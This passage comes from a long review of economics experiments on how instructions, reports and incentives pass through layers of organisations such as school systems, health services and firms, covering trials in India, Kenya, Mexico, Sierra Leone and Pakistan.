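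The most important result for schools is the subordinates' weak effort. The model predicts that a teacher will investigate less if her principal may overrule her. Subordinates in the experiment made even less effort than the model predicts, so a principal who relied on it would underestimate how much investigation is lost when she keeps control.

Fehr and colleagues infer from the first result that people value authority for its own sake. People may also keep control because they expect to get good advice. Ernest Lai and Wooyoung Lim gave managers a choice between listening to a fully informed worker and letting her decide. Many kept the decision even in a game where in theory they should have delegated. Lai and Lim suggested that these managers expected the worker to be less cunning than theory assumes and to tell them something useful, which is reasonable given Cai and Wang's results.

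Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026), in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, added the option of partial delegation. In their experiment, a manager must pick one of three projects, but only the worker knows which of four situations they are in. In three of the situations, both want the same project. In the fourth, the worker's favourite earns the manager 10 points, the manager's favourite earns him 120, and a compromise earns them 80 each. If there is a 60 per cent chance that they want the same project, the manager can expect 60 points if he lets the worker choose freely and 64 if he always picks his own favourite from the fourth situation. He can expect 70 if he lets the worker choose but rules out the worker's favourite from the fourth situation.

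The managers who delegated followed this logic and imposed tighter limits when agreement was less likely. But managers' choice of whether to delegate showed no clear relation to the chance of agreement, and they often kept the decision and asked for advice. Workers almost always told the truth when both sides wanted the same thing, and distorted it mainly when the two sides wanted different things. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof think that a modest number of trusting managers could be enough to produce this pattern. If a few managers believe whatever they hear, even a calculating worker gains from telling the truth when she wants the manager to know it.

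Dessein's calculation that a principal should delegate whenever a teacher could tell her anything credible is therefore probably too favourable to delegation. It compares letting the teacher decide with relying on the least honest advice that theory can justify, and people in laboratories give better advice than that. The effort results, however, favour delegation, because a teacher who has not yet learned which books suit her class may never find out if she expects the principal to choose them.

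### What a retold message loses

A message can also change when nobody gains from changing it. *Organizational Design and Error Propagation* (Breitmoser, Xue and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 252 participants at Wuhan University worked in chains of nine. The first person had 20 seconds to copy a string of 12 characters, the second copied the first person's version, and so on. In some groups, a person could earn 50 yuan (about $7) if their own copy matched the original string. In others, everybody earned it only if the ninth copy matched.

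People copied what was on their screens correctly 94 to 96 per cent of the time, but the ninth copy matched the original in 61 per cent of chains when the prize depended on the last copy, and in 68 per cent when it depended on each person's own copy. Williamson's multiplication predicts similar figures, since 0.94 to the power of nine is 0.57 and 0.96 to the power of nine is 0.69. People's accuracy hardly depended on their place in the chain or on how reliable they thought the earlier copies were. Game theory had predicted that people would stop trying once they thought the chain had probably already failed, which would leave almost no correct copies at the end.

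In two further versions, anybody after the first person could pay 3 or 15 yuan to see the original string. They did this in only about one task in six, but 86 to 89 per cent of the final copies were then correct. A few people who go back to the source can correct most of the errors, because each check removes all the earlier ones at once. In a district, the equivalent would be a principal or coach occasionally reading the trial report itself.

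Unlike copying errors, the omissions people make when they retell something in their own words are not random. Graeber, Noy and Roth (2025), in *The Transmission of Reliable and Unreliable Information*, ran online experiments with more than 5,000 participants. Some participants heard a one-minute economic forecast and then recorded a voice message passing it on. The forecast predicted either a rise or a fall, and it had either strong evidence or weak evidence and an unsure speaker. Participants' pay depended on how closely their message matched the original's effect on other listeners' beliefs, which gave them an incentive to retell it accurately.

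Nearly all of the retold messages included the prediction, but only about a third gave any sign of how reliable it was. People who heard the originals could easily tell high forecasts from low ones and strong evidence from weak. Among people who heard only the retold versions, the perceived difference between high and low forecasts shrank by about a third, and the perceived difference between strong and weak evidence shrank by about nine-tenths. Retelling made strong forecasts sound weaker and weak ones stronger. People who heard the originals changed their minds twice as much after a strong forecast as after a weak one, but people who heard retold versions changed theirs about equally after both.

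A teacher who hears about the reading trials from a colleague will therefore probably form much the same estimate of the programme's effect whether or not the trials were precise.

Graeber and colleagues then looked for the reason that more information about reliability was lost than about the prediction. Participants rated the two as equally important. When they could choose which one to earn their bonus for conveying, most chose reliability and expected it to be easier to convey. They also answered correctly when asked about it afterwards, so they hadn't forgotten it. Even when the researchers paid them equally for conveying both, they lost about 70 per cent of the information about reliability and 30 per cent of the prediction. A reminder on the recording screen to mention both removed the gap entirely.

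The speakers didn't seem to think about how sure the forecaster was while they were talking. Everyday conversation may train people this way, since in a large collection of recorded British conversations, people who asked for information almost never asked how reliable it was.

This is March and Simon's uncertainty absorption occurring without a motive. The principal who left the director's doubts out of his note to staff may not have been trying to win them over, and he may have understood the trials. If a director asked him how sure the researchers were, he could probably tell her. However, the experiment covers only a single spoken retelling, and a principal can forward a written memo unchanged.

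### The missing experiment

In the chain models, an intermediary receives a message, has his own aims, and chooses what to pass on. Few experiments have put a person in that position. Blume and colleagues used a device instead of a person, the participants in Breitmoser and colleagues' experiment all had the same aims, and those in the retelling experiments earned money for retelling faithfully.

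In *Corporate hierarchy and vertical information flow inside the firm* (Reitzig and Maciejovsky, 2015), sixty students acted as middle managers and decided which of ten ideas to send up. Five were worth pursuing. A student could pay to find out exactly how good an idea was, but could afford this for only six. A computer simulated either one or two superiors, who checked the ideas again. One economic theory predicts that managers with more superiors will send up more ideas, because they can rely on those superiors to catch their mistakes.

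The students sent up slightly more ideas with two superiors than with one, but the difference could easily have been chance. When they lost 200 points for each idea they sent up, to represent the trouble of answering questions about it, an extra superior reduced the number by about two in ten. When they lost 400 points for each bad idea they sent up, an extra superior made little difference. Reitzig and Maciejovsky also found, in records from a large consumer goods company, that managers in business units with more layers passed on fewer employee proposals.

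These results suggest that effort may do more than fear of blame to keep a middle layer silent, but the experimenters chose how many points to deduct for each. It is an open question whether filling in a form for the district feels more like losing 200 points or 20 to a real principal. The superiors were also computer programs, so the students could not flatter or annoy them.

Kuang, Majerczyk and Yang (2023), in *The Behavioral Effects of Social Distance and Residual Claim Distribution*, ran an experiment with subordinates, managers and owners. Each subordinate knew the true cost of a job and could report a higher one, which left less for her manager and the owner to share. Some subordinates first competed in a contest as their manager's partner, and others competed alone. When the manager and owner split what was left equally, the subordinates who had partnered with their manager padded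 their reports less. When the manager got only 5 per cent, they padded more and worried less about what the manager would think. In a second study, experienced employees who felt closer to their own manager expected more tolerance of padding. A teacher on good terms with a principal who pays none of the costs may therefore send the district less honest reports. But the manager in this game passes nothing on, so the experiment tests the person at the bottom of the chain.

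Several of the theory's most distinctive predictions therefore remain almost untested. Ambrus and colleagues predict that, if nobody randomises, the order of the people in the middle doesn't matter and only the most biased of them limits what gets through. An experiment could check this by having three or four students, each with a known bias, pass a grade along and then swap places. The copying experiment already suggests that the number of people matters too, because ten people who make honest mistakes do more harm than one.

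### From students to principals

Most of these participants were university students, and the results sometimes depend on which students are tested. In a pilot study, Reitzig and Maciejovsky tested engineering and science students from a leading college, who did send up more ideas when they had more superiors, as the economic theory predicts. The finding that senders reveal too much held in both Los Angeles and Taiwan, which makes it more credible, but neither group had long experience of communication within an organisation.

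The stakes probably matter more. An honest sender in Cai and Wang's game gave up a few points in a round, while a principal who rates teachers honestly may lose a colleague's friendship or a teacher he can't replace. Hsieh and Wang cite an earlier experiment by Uri Gneezy in which people lied more often when they gained more by it or it hurt the other person less. The extra honesty seen in the laboratory might therefore shrink in a district that attaches large bonuses to its reports.

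Researchers usually pair strangers for a single round so that no one can build a reputation or punish a liar. This is the cleanest way to test a model of a one-off exchange, but it poorly represents a principal and teacher who have worked together for eight years. Long acquaintance could make them more honest with each other or help them hide things from the district, and the experiment with managers and owners suggests that both can happen. Laboratory players also know each other's bias exactly, whereas teachers have to guess why the director likes a programme.

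The retelling result seems the most likely to carry over to schools, because it doesn't depend on stakes or strategy. People left out the uncertainty even though they had no motive to hide it and could still remember it. Principals also have many other demands on their attention, which may make them more likely to leave it out. A district could test a remedy at little expense by adding a line to its memo template that asks how sure the researchers were, then comparing what teachers understood in schools with and without the line.

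## Field experiments on programmes sent down to schools

Field experiments reveal most about a chain of layers when researchers record what supervisors and teachers did as well as how pupils scored.

### School ratings in Madhya Pradesh

In 2016, only 31 per cent of fifth-graders in the government schools of Madhya Pradesh, a large state in central India, could read a second-grade text. Teacher absence rose from 18 per cent in 2003 to 26 per cent in 2010. These figures come from *The Impact of a Public Sector Management Program on Student Learning Outcomes*, a summary by J-PAL, a network of economists who run randomised trials.

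An instruction from the state passes through districts, blocks and clusters of around forty schools before it reaches a head teacher. In 2014 the state launched a programme to improve school management, with help from Absolute Return for Kids, an education organisation based in London.

Cluster coordinators assessed each school together with an outside evaluator, often someone such as a retired head teacher. They covered seven areas, including teaching, management and relations with parents, and produced a rating. The school used it to write an improvement plan with small, concrete steps, and uploaded the plan to a website. Coordinators were supposed to return every quarter to review progress, and senior officials could look up the results online. The programme did not change anybody's incentives, so schools faced no penalty for ignoring their plans.

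Muralidharan and Singh (2020), in *Improving Public Sector Management at Scale*, tested the programme in five districts with 11,235 schools. A lottery assigned 51 clusters, with 1,774 schools, to the programme and 102 clusters, with 3,661 schools, to a comparison group. All the schools in a cluster were in the same group, so no coordinator had to run the programme in some schools and leave it out of others. Researchers visited a random sample of schools three times between September 2015 and February 2016, and ran their own tests of pupils in March 2016.

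| Layer | Its part in the programme | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinators and outside evaluators | Assess and rate each school | They assessed 93% of schools, and the ratings were informative |
| Schools | Write and upload an improvement plan | They did so |
| Supervisors | Return regularly to check and help | They visited no more often than in the comparison schools, and their inspection notes were no different |
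| Teachers | Teach better and more | A third were absent in both groups, and those present taught for no longer and checked no more homework |
| Pupils | Learn more | Scores did not rise on the state's tests or the researchers' own |

The instruction passed through four levels of administration but stopped at the first step that left no document on the website. Because a lottery decided which clusters took part, the lack of additional visits is as much an experimental result as the test scores. The trial can't show that more visits would have helped, because the number of visits didn't rise. Teachers were absent a third of the time and might have ignored a supervisor too.

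Pupils' scores showed no gain three to four months after the programme, or 15 to 18 months after it began. The tests might have missed a small gain, but this seems unlikely because neither supervision nor teaching changed in a way that could have produced one.

Tirole's model predicts generous ratings when a bonus depends on them. Nothing depended on these ratings, which may explain both why they were informative and why nobody acted on them.

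### How it looked from above

Muralidharan and Singh later interviewed principals, teachers and field supervisors in six districts. Many school staff had treated the programme as data collection. They submitted the assessment and the plan on time, and then the programme effectively stopped. Supervisors were meant to coach schools and hold them to account, but people in the system saw them mainly as a channel for paperwork. Staff had also seen many government policies come and go and did not expect this one to last, according to a summary of the research in India Development Review, an online magazine.

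Senior officials monitored the number of completed assessments and uploaded plans. By that measure the programme had gone very well.

The reports that schools had completed their assessments were accurate, unlike the forms in the earlier example, which principals tick whatever happens. But the website would have shown 93 per cent whether or not lessons had improved, so the figure gave officials no reason to think that pupils were learning more. The state's annual test scores might have been more informative if audits had not put them in doubt.

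The state extended the programme to about 25,000 schools, as it had planned from the start. By then the programme was part of a national scheme, Shaala Siddhi, which has since reached more than 600,000 schools. The government expects the scheme to cover about 1.6 million eventually.

The state government knew about the trial's results and tried to respond to them, so misleading paperwork is not the whole explanation. Schools in the second phase had to assess themselves, with outside assessors checking the answers, and write more detailed plans. At training sessions, the state told schools to concentrate on teaching, pupils' learning and working with parents. Muralidharan and Singh evaluated this version too and again found no effect on learning.

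The second result is weaker evidence than the first because the expansion had no lottery, and schools in the programme may have differed from the others in ways that hid a gain. But the result is about what one would expect, because the state had sent down a better recommendation and even more paperwork, while a supervisor who stayed in the office still faced no penalty.

Muralidharan and Singh offer three explanations. Supervisors and teachers had no incentive to do more, officials could see only the paperwork, and the programme added work to departments that were already short of staff. All three fit the evidence. A coordinator who reviewed each of forty schools quarterly would make 160 visits a year, about three a week, on top of existing duties, whereas uploading a plan takes much less time.

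Each explanation suggests a different remedy, and researchers can't tell from the trial which explanation is right. A bonus would do little for a coordinator who has no time, and extra staff would do little if nobody minds whether the visits take place. To test the explanations, researchers would have to add staff in some clusters, and incentives or better measurement in others. Trials that change pay or decision rights at a single layer come closer to such a test.

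### One contract, two employers

Teachers in Madhya Pradesh risked nothing by ignoring the programme. The Kenyan government tried to give teachers something to lose by hiring contract teachers, who work for a fixed term on lower pay than civil servants and can expect another contract only if they do well. Charities had already run successful trials of contract teachers in Kenya and elsewhere.

Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya*, report a trial in 192 government primary schools. A lottery gave 64 schools money for a contract teacher employed by the Ministry of Education and gave another 64 a contract teacher employed by World Vision Kenya, the local branch of an international charity. The other 64 received nothing. Contracts, timing and instructions to schools were the same for both employers, and the teachers worked for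 up to 17 months.

Pupils in the charity's schools ended up 0.18 SD ahead of those in the comparison schools. In the government's schools the gain was 0.02 SD, indistinguishable from zero.

The gap between the charity and the government appears only after adjusting for scores before the trial. Without the adjustment, the gains are 0.15 for the charity and 0.12 for the government. The government's schools happened to start 0.14 SD above the comparison schools, and the charity's 0.04 above, so the government schools' later lead largely existed before the trial. Bold and colleagues checked for mistakes and tampering and found no sign of either. They had tested the pupils before the draw, which they made by pulling coloured balls from bags. Adjusting seems right, but the evidence for a gap between the two employers is not overwhelming. Chance alone would produce one at least that large about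 one time in eleven, or one in twenty-seven with a different method of adjustment.

If the gap is real, schools' failure to hire does not explain it. About 87 per cent of schools in each group found a teacher at some point, and nearly all of these teachers worked in the right grade at least some of the time. Schools in both groups departed from the instructions in the same way. They were supposed to split a class in two, but often seem to have moved the existing teacher elsewhere, so class sizes fell by only about a tenth.

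Researchers looked for differences further along by visiting schools and interviewing 111 of the contract teachers after the trial.

| | Charity's schools | Government's schools |
|---|---|---|
| Schools with at least one monitoring visit | 96% | 85% |
| Average delay in paying the teacher | 2.1 months | 3.0 months |
| Teacher present when researchers visited | 73% | 63% |
| Teacher a friend or relative of school staff or committee members | 37% | 67% |
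| Teacher felt that the national union represented them | 15% | 38% |

The difference in teachers' presence could easily be due to chance. Whether teachers had friends at the school had no clear connection with how much pupils learned. Each extra month of delay in teachers' pay was associated with a loss of about 0.06 SD in learning, and teachers' feeling that the union represented them was associated with a loss of about 0.2 SD.

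In October 2010, four months after the trial began, the government hired 18,000 contract teachers across the country. The teachers' union sued and went on strike, and in September 2011 the government agreed to make all of them permanent civil servants. Formally this had nothing to do with the teachers in the trial, but those working for the government could reasonably suspect that they would be made permanent too. A contract that rewards good work with renewal gives little incentive to somebody who expects to be made permanent anyway.

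The evidence fits this explanation. In the government's schools, gains were 0.26 to 0.29 SD smaller where the teacher had contact with the union or worked alongside one of the 18,000. In the charity's schools, such contact made no difference. Bold and colleagues estimate that the political backlash accounts for roughly half of the gap between the two employers.

In the earlier game between the director, the principal and the teacher, everyone knew the size of the penalty for disobedience. The Kenyan teachers had to guess it, and teachers with the same written contract seem to have guessed differently depending on who employed them. On this reading, the main failure was at the top, where the government could not make its threat believable, though the offices that paid people late also contributed.

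The lottery assigned teachers to employers, so it can show that the employer mattered. Contact with union representatives and late pay were not randomly assigned, so remoteness or bad management might have caused both late pay and poor teaching.

Other lotteries within the trial varied the contract. Some teachers earned $121 a month and others $67, some schools did their own hiring, and some school committees received training in supervising the teacher. Under the charity, pupils gained most (0.81 SD) with high pay, a trained committee and local hiring. Under the government, they gained most (0.53 SD) with high pay, a trained committee and central hiring. Each figure comes from only four schools, so the exact sizes mean very little. The pattern suggests that the government could run the programme well in some form.

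The ministry adopted a different form nationally. It hired the 18,000 teachers without training the committees, and by the end the teachers faced no prospect of losing their jobs. In the trial, the nearest equivalent under the government had an effect of −0.25 SD, which again came from four schools and was indistinguishable from zero. The ministry could not have learned this in time, because it came under political pressure to expand a year before the trial ended.

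The expansion of programmes is now a research subject of its own, and *Enhancing Human Capital in Children* (2025), by Agostinelli, Avitabile and Bobba, is a case study from Mexico. Another Mexican experiment deals with the narrower question of how much is lost when officials train one another.

### Training at second and third hand

With 100,000 primary schools, Mexico's government couldn't send an expert to every principal, so it used a cascade. A team of professional trainers taught a tenth of the supervisors in each state, those supervisors taught the others, and all the supervisors then taught the principals in their own areas. Most principals therefore got the material third-hand.

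The training covered two tools, with 40 hours on each. One was a test of basic reading and arithmetic, with software that picked out pupils who had fallen behind. The other was a method of observing lessons so that principals could give teachers useful feedback.

Romero, Bedoya and colleagues (2022), in *Direct vs indirect management training*, compared cascade training with direct training by professionals in 1,198 schools. After two years, principals' management was 0.13 SD better in the schools with direct training. Pupils' scores were no different, and the results rule out an effect on them above 0.086 SD.

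The cascade lost some of the effect of direct training, but the trial can't show what share, because every school received training. If direct training improves management by 0.20 SD compared with no training, the cascade improves it by 0.07 SD, about a third as much. If direct training improves it by 0.60 SD, the cascade improves it by 0.47 SD, more than three-quarters as much, and may be good value. The trial also can't show whether the loss happened between supervisors or between a supervisor and the principals, because the lottery assigned the cascade as a whole.

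An earlier version, *School Management, Grants, and Test Scores* (Romero, Bedoya and colleagues, 2021), includes 199 schools that received cascade training but no money, alongside schools that also got a yearly grant of $5 to $50 per pupil. The grant alone had no clear effect on management or test scores. Schools with both the grant and the direct training were managed 0.26 SD better than schools with neither, but their pupils' scores were not clearly higher.

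A second break, or perhaps only a very weak link, seems to lie between the principal's office and the classroom. Before the programme began, schools whose management was one standard deviation better had test scores less than 0.1 SD higher. Even if management caused all of that difference, a 0.13 SD improvement in management would raise scores by at most about 0.013 SD, far too little for even a trial of this size to detect. A finding of no effect on scores was therefore to be expected, even if every principal used the tools well.

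Romero and colleagues say much the same, and add that learning might take longer than two years to improve. They compare their result with the one from Madhya Pradesh, where principals' incentives did not change either. But in the United States, Roland Fryer found in an experiment that training principals in management raised pupils' scores within a year. So the number of layers can't fully explain the difference, but we can't tell from the Mexican design what the American schools had that the Mexican ones lacked.

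### Following a programme before changing it

In these trials the people at the top wanted their instructions followed, and the researchers counted any departure as a loss. But the teacher in the reading example had a good reason to depart from her instructions, because half of her class could already read simple words. James Kim, a Harvard education researcher, and colleagues tested when such changes help.

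*Why Evidence-Backed Programs Might Fall Short in Your School* (Hill, 2021) describes a trial in which teachers chosen at random followed a reading programme closely for a year and spent the next year adapting it. For instance, they matched books better to pupils' reading levels and added work with parents. Their pupils did better than those of teachers who kept following the programme closely and those of teachers who adapted it without following it first.

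The comparison with teachers who never adapted the programme suggests that teachers can know something useful that its designers left out. The comparison with teachers who adapted it at once suggests that teachers need to know the programme before they can judge what to change, but the reason is unclear. A year of close practice might teach them which parts matter, or it might just make the lessons run smoothly enough to leave time for improvements.

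If the chain breaks here, it breaks at the teacher, and only when she changes the programme too early. The colleague who kept using her old worksheets would count as a bad case, because she never learned the programme she thought she was following. The teacher who cut the lessons to two mornings is harder to classify, because she knew her pupils but could not have known in August which parts of the programme they would miss.

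Hill and a colleague, Anna Erickson, also used 72 studies of school programmes to compare how fully schools carried them out with whether pupils gained. Schools that dropped much of a programme seldom saw benefits. Those that followed it moderately well did about as well as those that followed it very closely. If the reading programme is typical, teaching four lessons out of five would probably be enough, but teaching two might not be. However, no one randomly assigned schools to follow a programme closely. Schools that manage it may have better leaders or an easier year, and their pupils might have gained more anyway.

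Hill lists four reasons why programmes fail in schools: teachers' will, their skill, the organisation's capacity, and how well the programme fits local needs and other instructions. Will and skill roughly match the differences in aims and understanding that alter a message on its way down. Capacity would cover the Indian coordinators with too many schools to visit. Fit includes the possibility that a teacher receives several recommendations at once, which the models leave out. Hill mentions teachers who learned a new programme and then had the district bring in a conflicting classroom observation scheme or curriculum.

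A district that wanted to copy Kim's sequence would have to tell teachers, through their principals, to follow the programme exactly in the first year and then to change it where they saw fit in the second. Teachers who doubted that they would ever be allowed to change it might start adapting in the first year. A principal who had spent that year insisting on five lessons a week might find it hard to stop.

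## Field experiments on pay and authority at different layers

Madhya Pradesh could have tried to get supervisors to visit schools more often by paying them for each visit, paying teachers for results, or letting head teachers make more of the decisions, but the trial there tested none of these measures. Researchers elsewhere have tested similar ones by changing little besides who earned a bonus or who had the right to decide.

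### One bonus and three ways to pay it

Sierra Leone has one of the world's highest rates of death in childbirth, and its government relies on about 15,000 part-time community health workers to serve its villages. Each worker visits pregnant women and families with young children in one village, gives advice, treats mild malaria and refers serious cases to a clinic. Most have no medical background, and their neighbours know them as farmers or shopkeepers. Each supervisor trains about eight workers and joins some of their visits, which helps convince villagers that the workers are competent.

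*The Allocation of Incentives in Multilayered Organizations* (Deserranno, Caria and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in 372 of these teams. A lottery divided the teams into four equal groups. In three groups, each visit a worker made and reported by text message earned a bonus of 2,000 leones (about 25 cents) on top of salaries. The worker got the whole bonus in one group, her supervisor got it in another, and they split it equally in the third. The fourth group got no bonus. The scheme ran from May 2018 to August 2019.

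The researchers measured visits by asking three households in each village how many they had received in roughly the past six months. They did not use the text messages because the bonus might affect what workers reported.

| Who earned the bonus | Visits per household in six months | Gain over no bonus | Share of visits reported by text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 5.3 | – | 23% |
| Worker | 7.4 | 2.1 | 90% |
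| Supervisor | 7.4 | 2.1 | 41% |
| Both, half each | 8.7 | 3.4 | 51% |

The article's abstract gives the advantage of sharing as 61 per cent, based on gains over the group with no bonus (3.4 visits against 2.1). In total visits, households in the shared group received 8.7 against 7.4, about 17 per cent more.

The visits did not get shorter, and workers did not concentrate on easier-to-reach households. Without a bonus, 75 per cent of women had at least four check-ups before giving birth. The shared bonus raised this by 5.8 percentage points, according to J-PAL's *Pay for Performance Incentives for Healthcare Workers and Their Supervisors*. Fewer young children had recently had a fever. The researchers found no clear effect on child deaths, but the trial was probably too short to show one.

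Before the results were released, social scientists predicted which scheme would produce the most visits. About half chose paying the worker alone, and a quarter chose sharing the bonus between worker and supervisor. Most governments also seem to favour paying the worker alone, since fewer than 2 per cent of similar health programmes offer bonuses to supervisors.

### Why half a bonus can do more than a whole one

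Deserranno and colleagues explain the result using a game with two main steps. The supervisor first decides how much to train the worker and whether to promise her part of his bonus for each visit. The worker then decides how hard to work.

Suppose the worker makes four visits a week for her salary alone. Extra effort alone would add two visits, and so would training from her supervisor alone. Both together would add seven, because a trained worker whom the villagers trust gets more done in each hour. Extra effort costs her $1.50 a week in time and trouble, training her costs her supervisor the same, and the bonus is $1 a visit.

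If the worker gets the whole bonus, she puts in extra effort because it earns her $2. The supervisor earns nothing by training her, so he doesn't, and the team makes six visits. If the supervisor gets the whole bonus, he trains her because it earns him $2, but she has no reason to put in extra effort, and the team again makes six visits.

Now suppose the worker and the supervisor each get 50 cents per visit. The supervisor works out what the worker will do. If he doesn't train her, extra effort would earn her only $1, so she won't make the effort, and he will earn $2 from four visits. If he does train her, extra effort will add five visits and earn her $2.50, so she will make it. The team will then make eleven visits, and he will earn $5.50, or $4 after the cost of training, so he trains her.

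Sharing the payment works best in this example because training and effort reinforce each other. If training and effort each added two visits whatever the other person did, 50 cents a visit wouldn't persuade either person, and the team would stay at four visits.

It also matters that the supervisor can't easily share the bonus himself. If he received the whole dollar, he could train the worker and promise her slightly more than 30 cents a visit. She would then make the extra effort, and he would keep about $6.20 after the cost of training, compared with $4.50 if he trained her and promised nothing. A worker who received the whole dollar could likewise pay her supervisor to train her. The economist Ronald Coase argued that if people can bargain freely, output doesn't depend on who gets the money first. But if the worker thinks her supervisor will keep his promise only one time in three, he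 would have to promise 90 cents a visit, and he would lose money if he kept his word.

The supervisors in Sierra Leone were free to share their bonuses but rarely did. Where supervisors got the whole bonus, 19 per cent passed something on, and the average amount was less than 3 per cent of what they received. Three-quarters of the supervisors the researchers later asked said it was inappropriate to pay workers for more visits, and more than half said workers wouldn't trust them to pay.

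Supervisors also didn't know how many visits each worker had reported, because the researchers told them only the team's total. If a ministry showed them each worker's count, there might be more sharing, though this wouldn't change their view that such payments are improper.

The evidence that training and effort reinforced each other is reasonable but indirect. The number of visits supervisors joined rose by about the same amount whether they got half the bonus or all of it, even though, allowing for unreported visits, they earned about 510 leones per visit when they shared the bonus and 820 when they didn't. In the model, a supervisor who gets half the bonus trains just as much because he expects the worker to respond with more effort. Sharing also had a much larger advantage over the other schemes for workers with less than four years' experience, who probably needed the training most.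 However, experience was not randomly assigned, and nobody measured the workers' effort directly.

The researchers fitted their model to the results and calculated that the worker should get 56 per cent of the bonus. An earlier draft, *Financial Incentives in Multi-Layered Organizations* (Deserranno, Caria and colleagues, 2021), put her share at 54 per cent. But the estimate of how much the supervisor's effort adds to the value of the worker's effort rose from at most 36 per cent in that draft to at most 146 per cent in the later one. The best split depends heavily on this estimate. If the two efforts reinforced each other just 10 per cent less, the worker should get about 80 per cent. The trial compared only three ways of dividing the bonus, so it is much better evidence that an equal split beats giving the whole bonus to one person than that any exact split is best.

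The result is hard to reconcile with theories that assume money moves easily between layers. An employer who pays only the contractor, for example, relies on him to pass some of the money on to the worker. Tirole's model of collusion assumes that a supervisor and a worker can easily make secret deals, but these pairs rarely made even permitted ones, although many had known each other for about four years. Deals in favours may be easier because nobody has to call them payments.

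### True reports that would have misled the ministry

Workers had a reason to invent visits, so each text message had to include the date and the patient's contact details, and every week the researchers contacted a random quarter of the households to confirm that the visit had happened. A worker caught inventing one would lose all further bonuses, and the researchers would report her to the ministry. The researchers made the same checks in all four groups. Among workers who got the whole bonus, 3.6 per cent reported at least one visit that the household didn't confirm, and the share was lower in the other two bonus groups.

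Workers far more often made visits without reporting them. Half of them blamed poor phone networks or faulty phones. They seem to have put up with these problems much more often when a text report earned them 2,000 leones than when it earned them 1,000 or nothing.

Workers who received the whole bonus sent 26 texts a month to report their visits, while those who shared it sent only 19 despite making more visits. Nearly every text was true, but the bonus affected how many of their visits workers reported, so a ministry that relied on the texts would have chosen the wrong scheme.

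The 2024 draft adds an earlier step to the model, in which the worker decides how much effort to put into reporting visits. Because her supervisor's bonus depends on her texts, she might report more than would otherwise suit her, to encourage him to train her. This reasoning seems a little too sophisticated for the setting, since the researchers told supervisors about their bonuses in a separate room and only about one worker in eight knew of them. The main result does not depend on this step, because sharing still came out best when the researchers simulated a scheme in which workers reported every visit.

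Sharing the bonus cost about 38,000 leones per worker a month, compared with 52,000 when the worker got all of it. Part of the saving came from unreported visits, for which nobody was paid.

### Paying students, teachers and principals in Mexico

The worker in the health trial could choose to make more visits on her own, but a teacher depends on her students to do some of the work. Behrman, Parker and colleagues (2012), in *Aligning Learning Incentives of Students and Teachers*, tested bonuses for mathematics results in 88 Mexican high schools with more than 40,000 students in total. The trial ran for three school years from 2008, and the article appeared in a journal in 2015.

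In 20 schools, only students could earn bonuses, up to 15,000 pesos (about $1,400) a year, depending on how far they had progressed. In another 20, only mathematics teachers could earn bonuses, set at 5 per cent of what their students' results would have earned under the student scheme. In a third group of 20, students and mathematics teachers both earned bonuses, plus extra for the results of their classmates or colleagues, and principals and teachers of other subjects also got a share. The remaining 28 schools had no bonuses.

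Paying students alone raised scores by 0.2 to 0.3 SD, depending on the grade and year, and paying teachers alone had almost no effect. Paying everybody raised scores by 0.3 to 0.6 SD. Among tenth-graders in the first year, the gains were 0.17 SD when only students were paid, 0.01 SD when only teachers were paid, and 0.31 SD when everybody was paid. A team that reran the code on the data in 2020 got the same 0.31, according to FORRT's *Aligning Learning Incentives of Students and Teachers*, an entry in a database of replications.

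These figures are corrected for cheating. Officials from outside the schools supervised the tests, but a statistical comparison of wrong answers suggested that many students had copied. In the third year, up to 24 per cent of eleventh-graders had copied in schools where everybody earned bonuses. In schools without bonuses, the share did not exceed 6 per cent in any grade or year. The researchers replaced the copiers' scores with estimates based mainly on their earlier results.

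Another problem is that students with no money at stake may not have tried very hard on the test. Even if the whole gain from paying students came from trying harder on the day, the researchers estimated that paying everybody would still have added 0.17 to 0.34 SD in the third year.

Results were much less encouraging on a national mathematics test that carried no bonuses. In the third year, twelfth-graders scored 0.18 SD higher where everybody earned bonuses, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and 0.19 SD lower where only students did. The two tests covered different material, and students may have saved their effort for the one with bonuses. It is still unclear how much mathematics they learned beyond what the bonus test covered.

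Two of the researchers, Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin, developed a model to explain the pattern. In the model, doing the minimum is no burden to a student, and a teacher's extra effort achieves nothing with students who do only that. A bonus for the teacher alone may therefore have no effect. If students also have a reason to work, her effort becomes useful, and a bonus for her can add to the gain.

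The logic is the same as in Sierra Leone, but the Mexican trial is weaker evidence for it. The Sierra Leone researchers divided one fixed bonus in different ways, whereas the Mexican schemes differed greatly in cost. Paying everybody cost 3,303 pesos per student, and paying only teachers cost 43. A full-time mathematics teacher earned about 6,300 pesos a year in bonuses in the teacher-only schools and about 19,100 where everybody got bonuses. To spend as much on teachers alone as it spent on paying everybody, the government would have had to give each teacher a bonus larger than their annual salary.

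The trial also can't show whether the principals' bonuses helped, because only the schools that paid everybody had them, and those schools differed from the others in several other ways.

### Footballs and a method that nobody wanted to use

In Sierra Leone, a worker who stayed silent lost only a small bonus. In Sialkot, Pakistan, a centre of football production, workers stood to lose part of their ordinary pay if their employers adopted a better method.

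Workers cut the hexagonal and pentagonal panels of a traditional football from sheets of artificial leather. Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues (2017), in *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption*, designed a cutting method that wasted less material and gave it to a random selection of firms. Nearly all would have gained by using it, but after 15 months few had adopted it.

Most firms paid their cutters and printers by the piece. The new method slowed these workers down, at least at first, and they earned nothing for saving material. Atkin and colleagues concluded that the workers resisted it in several ways, including by misinforming owners about its value. The owners relied on advice from the people whose pay the method would reduce. An owner who hears that a method isn't worthwhile also has little reason to change workers' pay to encourage its use, so the firm can easily keep using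 the old one.

The researchers then ran a second experiment in the firms that had received the new method. They offered one cutter and one printer in each firm about a month's earnings if they could show the owner that they could use the method. The payment was small for the firm but significantly increased adoption. The researchers found no clear relationship between slow adoption and the abilities of managers or workers, the size of the firm, or the quality of its footballs, according to J-PAL's *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption*.

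The result supports the prediction from cheap-talk models that bias limits what the people above can learn. But the payment may have worked both by compensating workers for their lost time and by requiring them to demonstrate the method in front of the owner, who could then judge it without relying on their word. The second effect falls outside cheap-talk models, which assume that advice can't be checked. Similarly, a school district might learn more by asking to see a lesson than by asking a teacher whether the programme works.

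### Who decides and who knows

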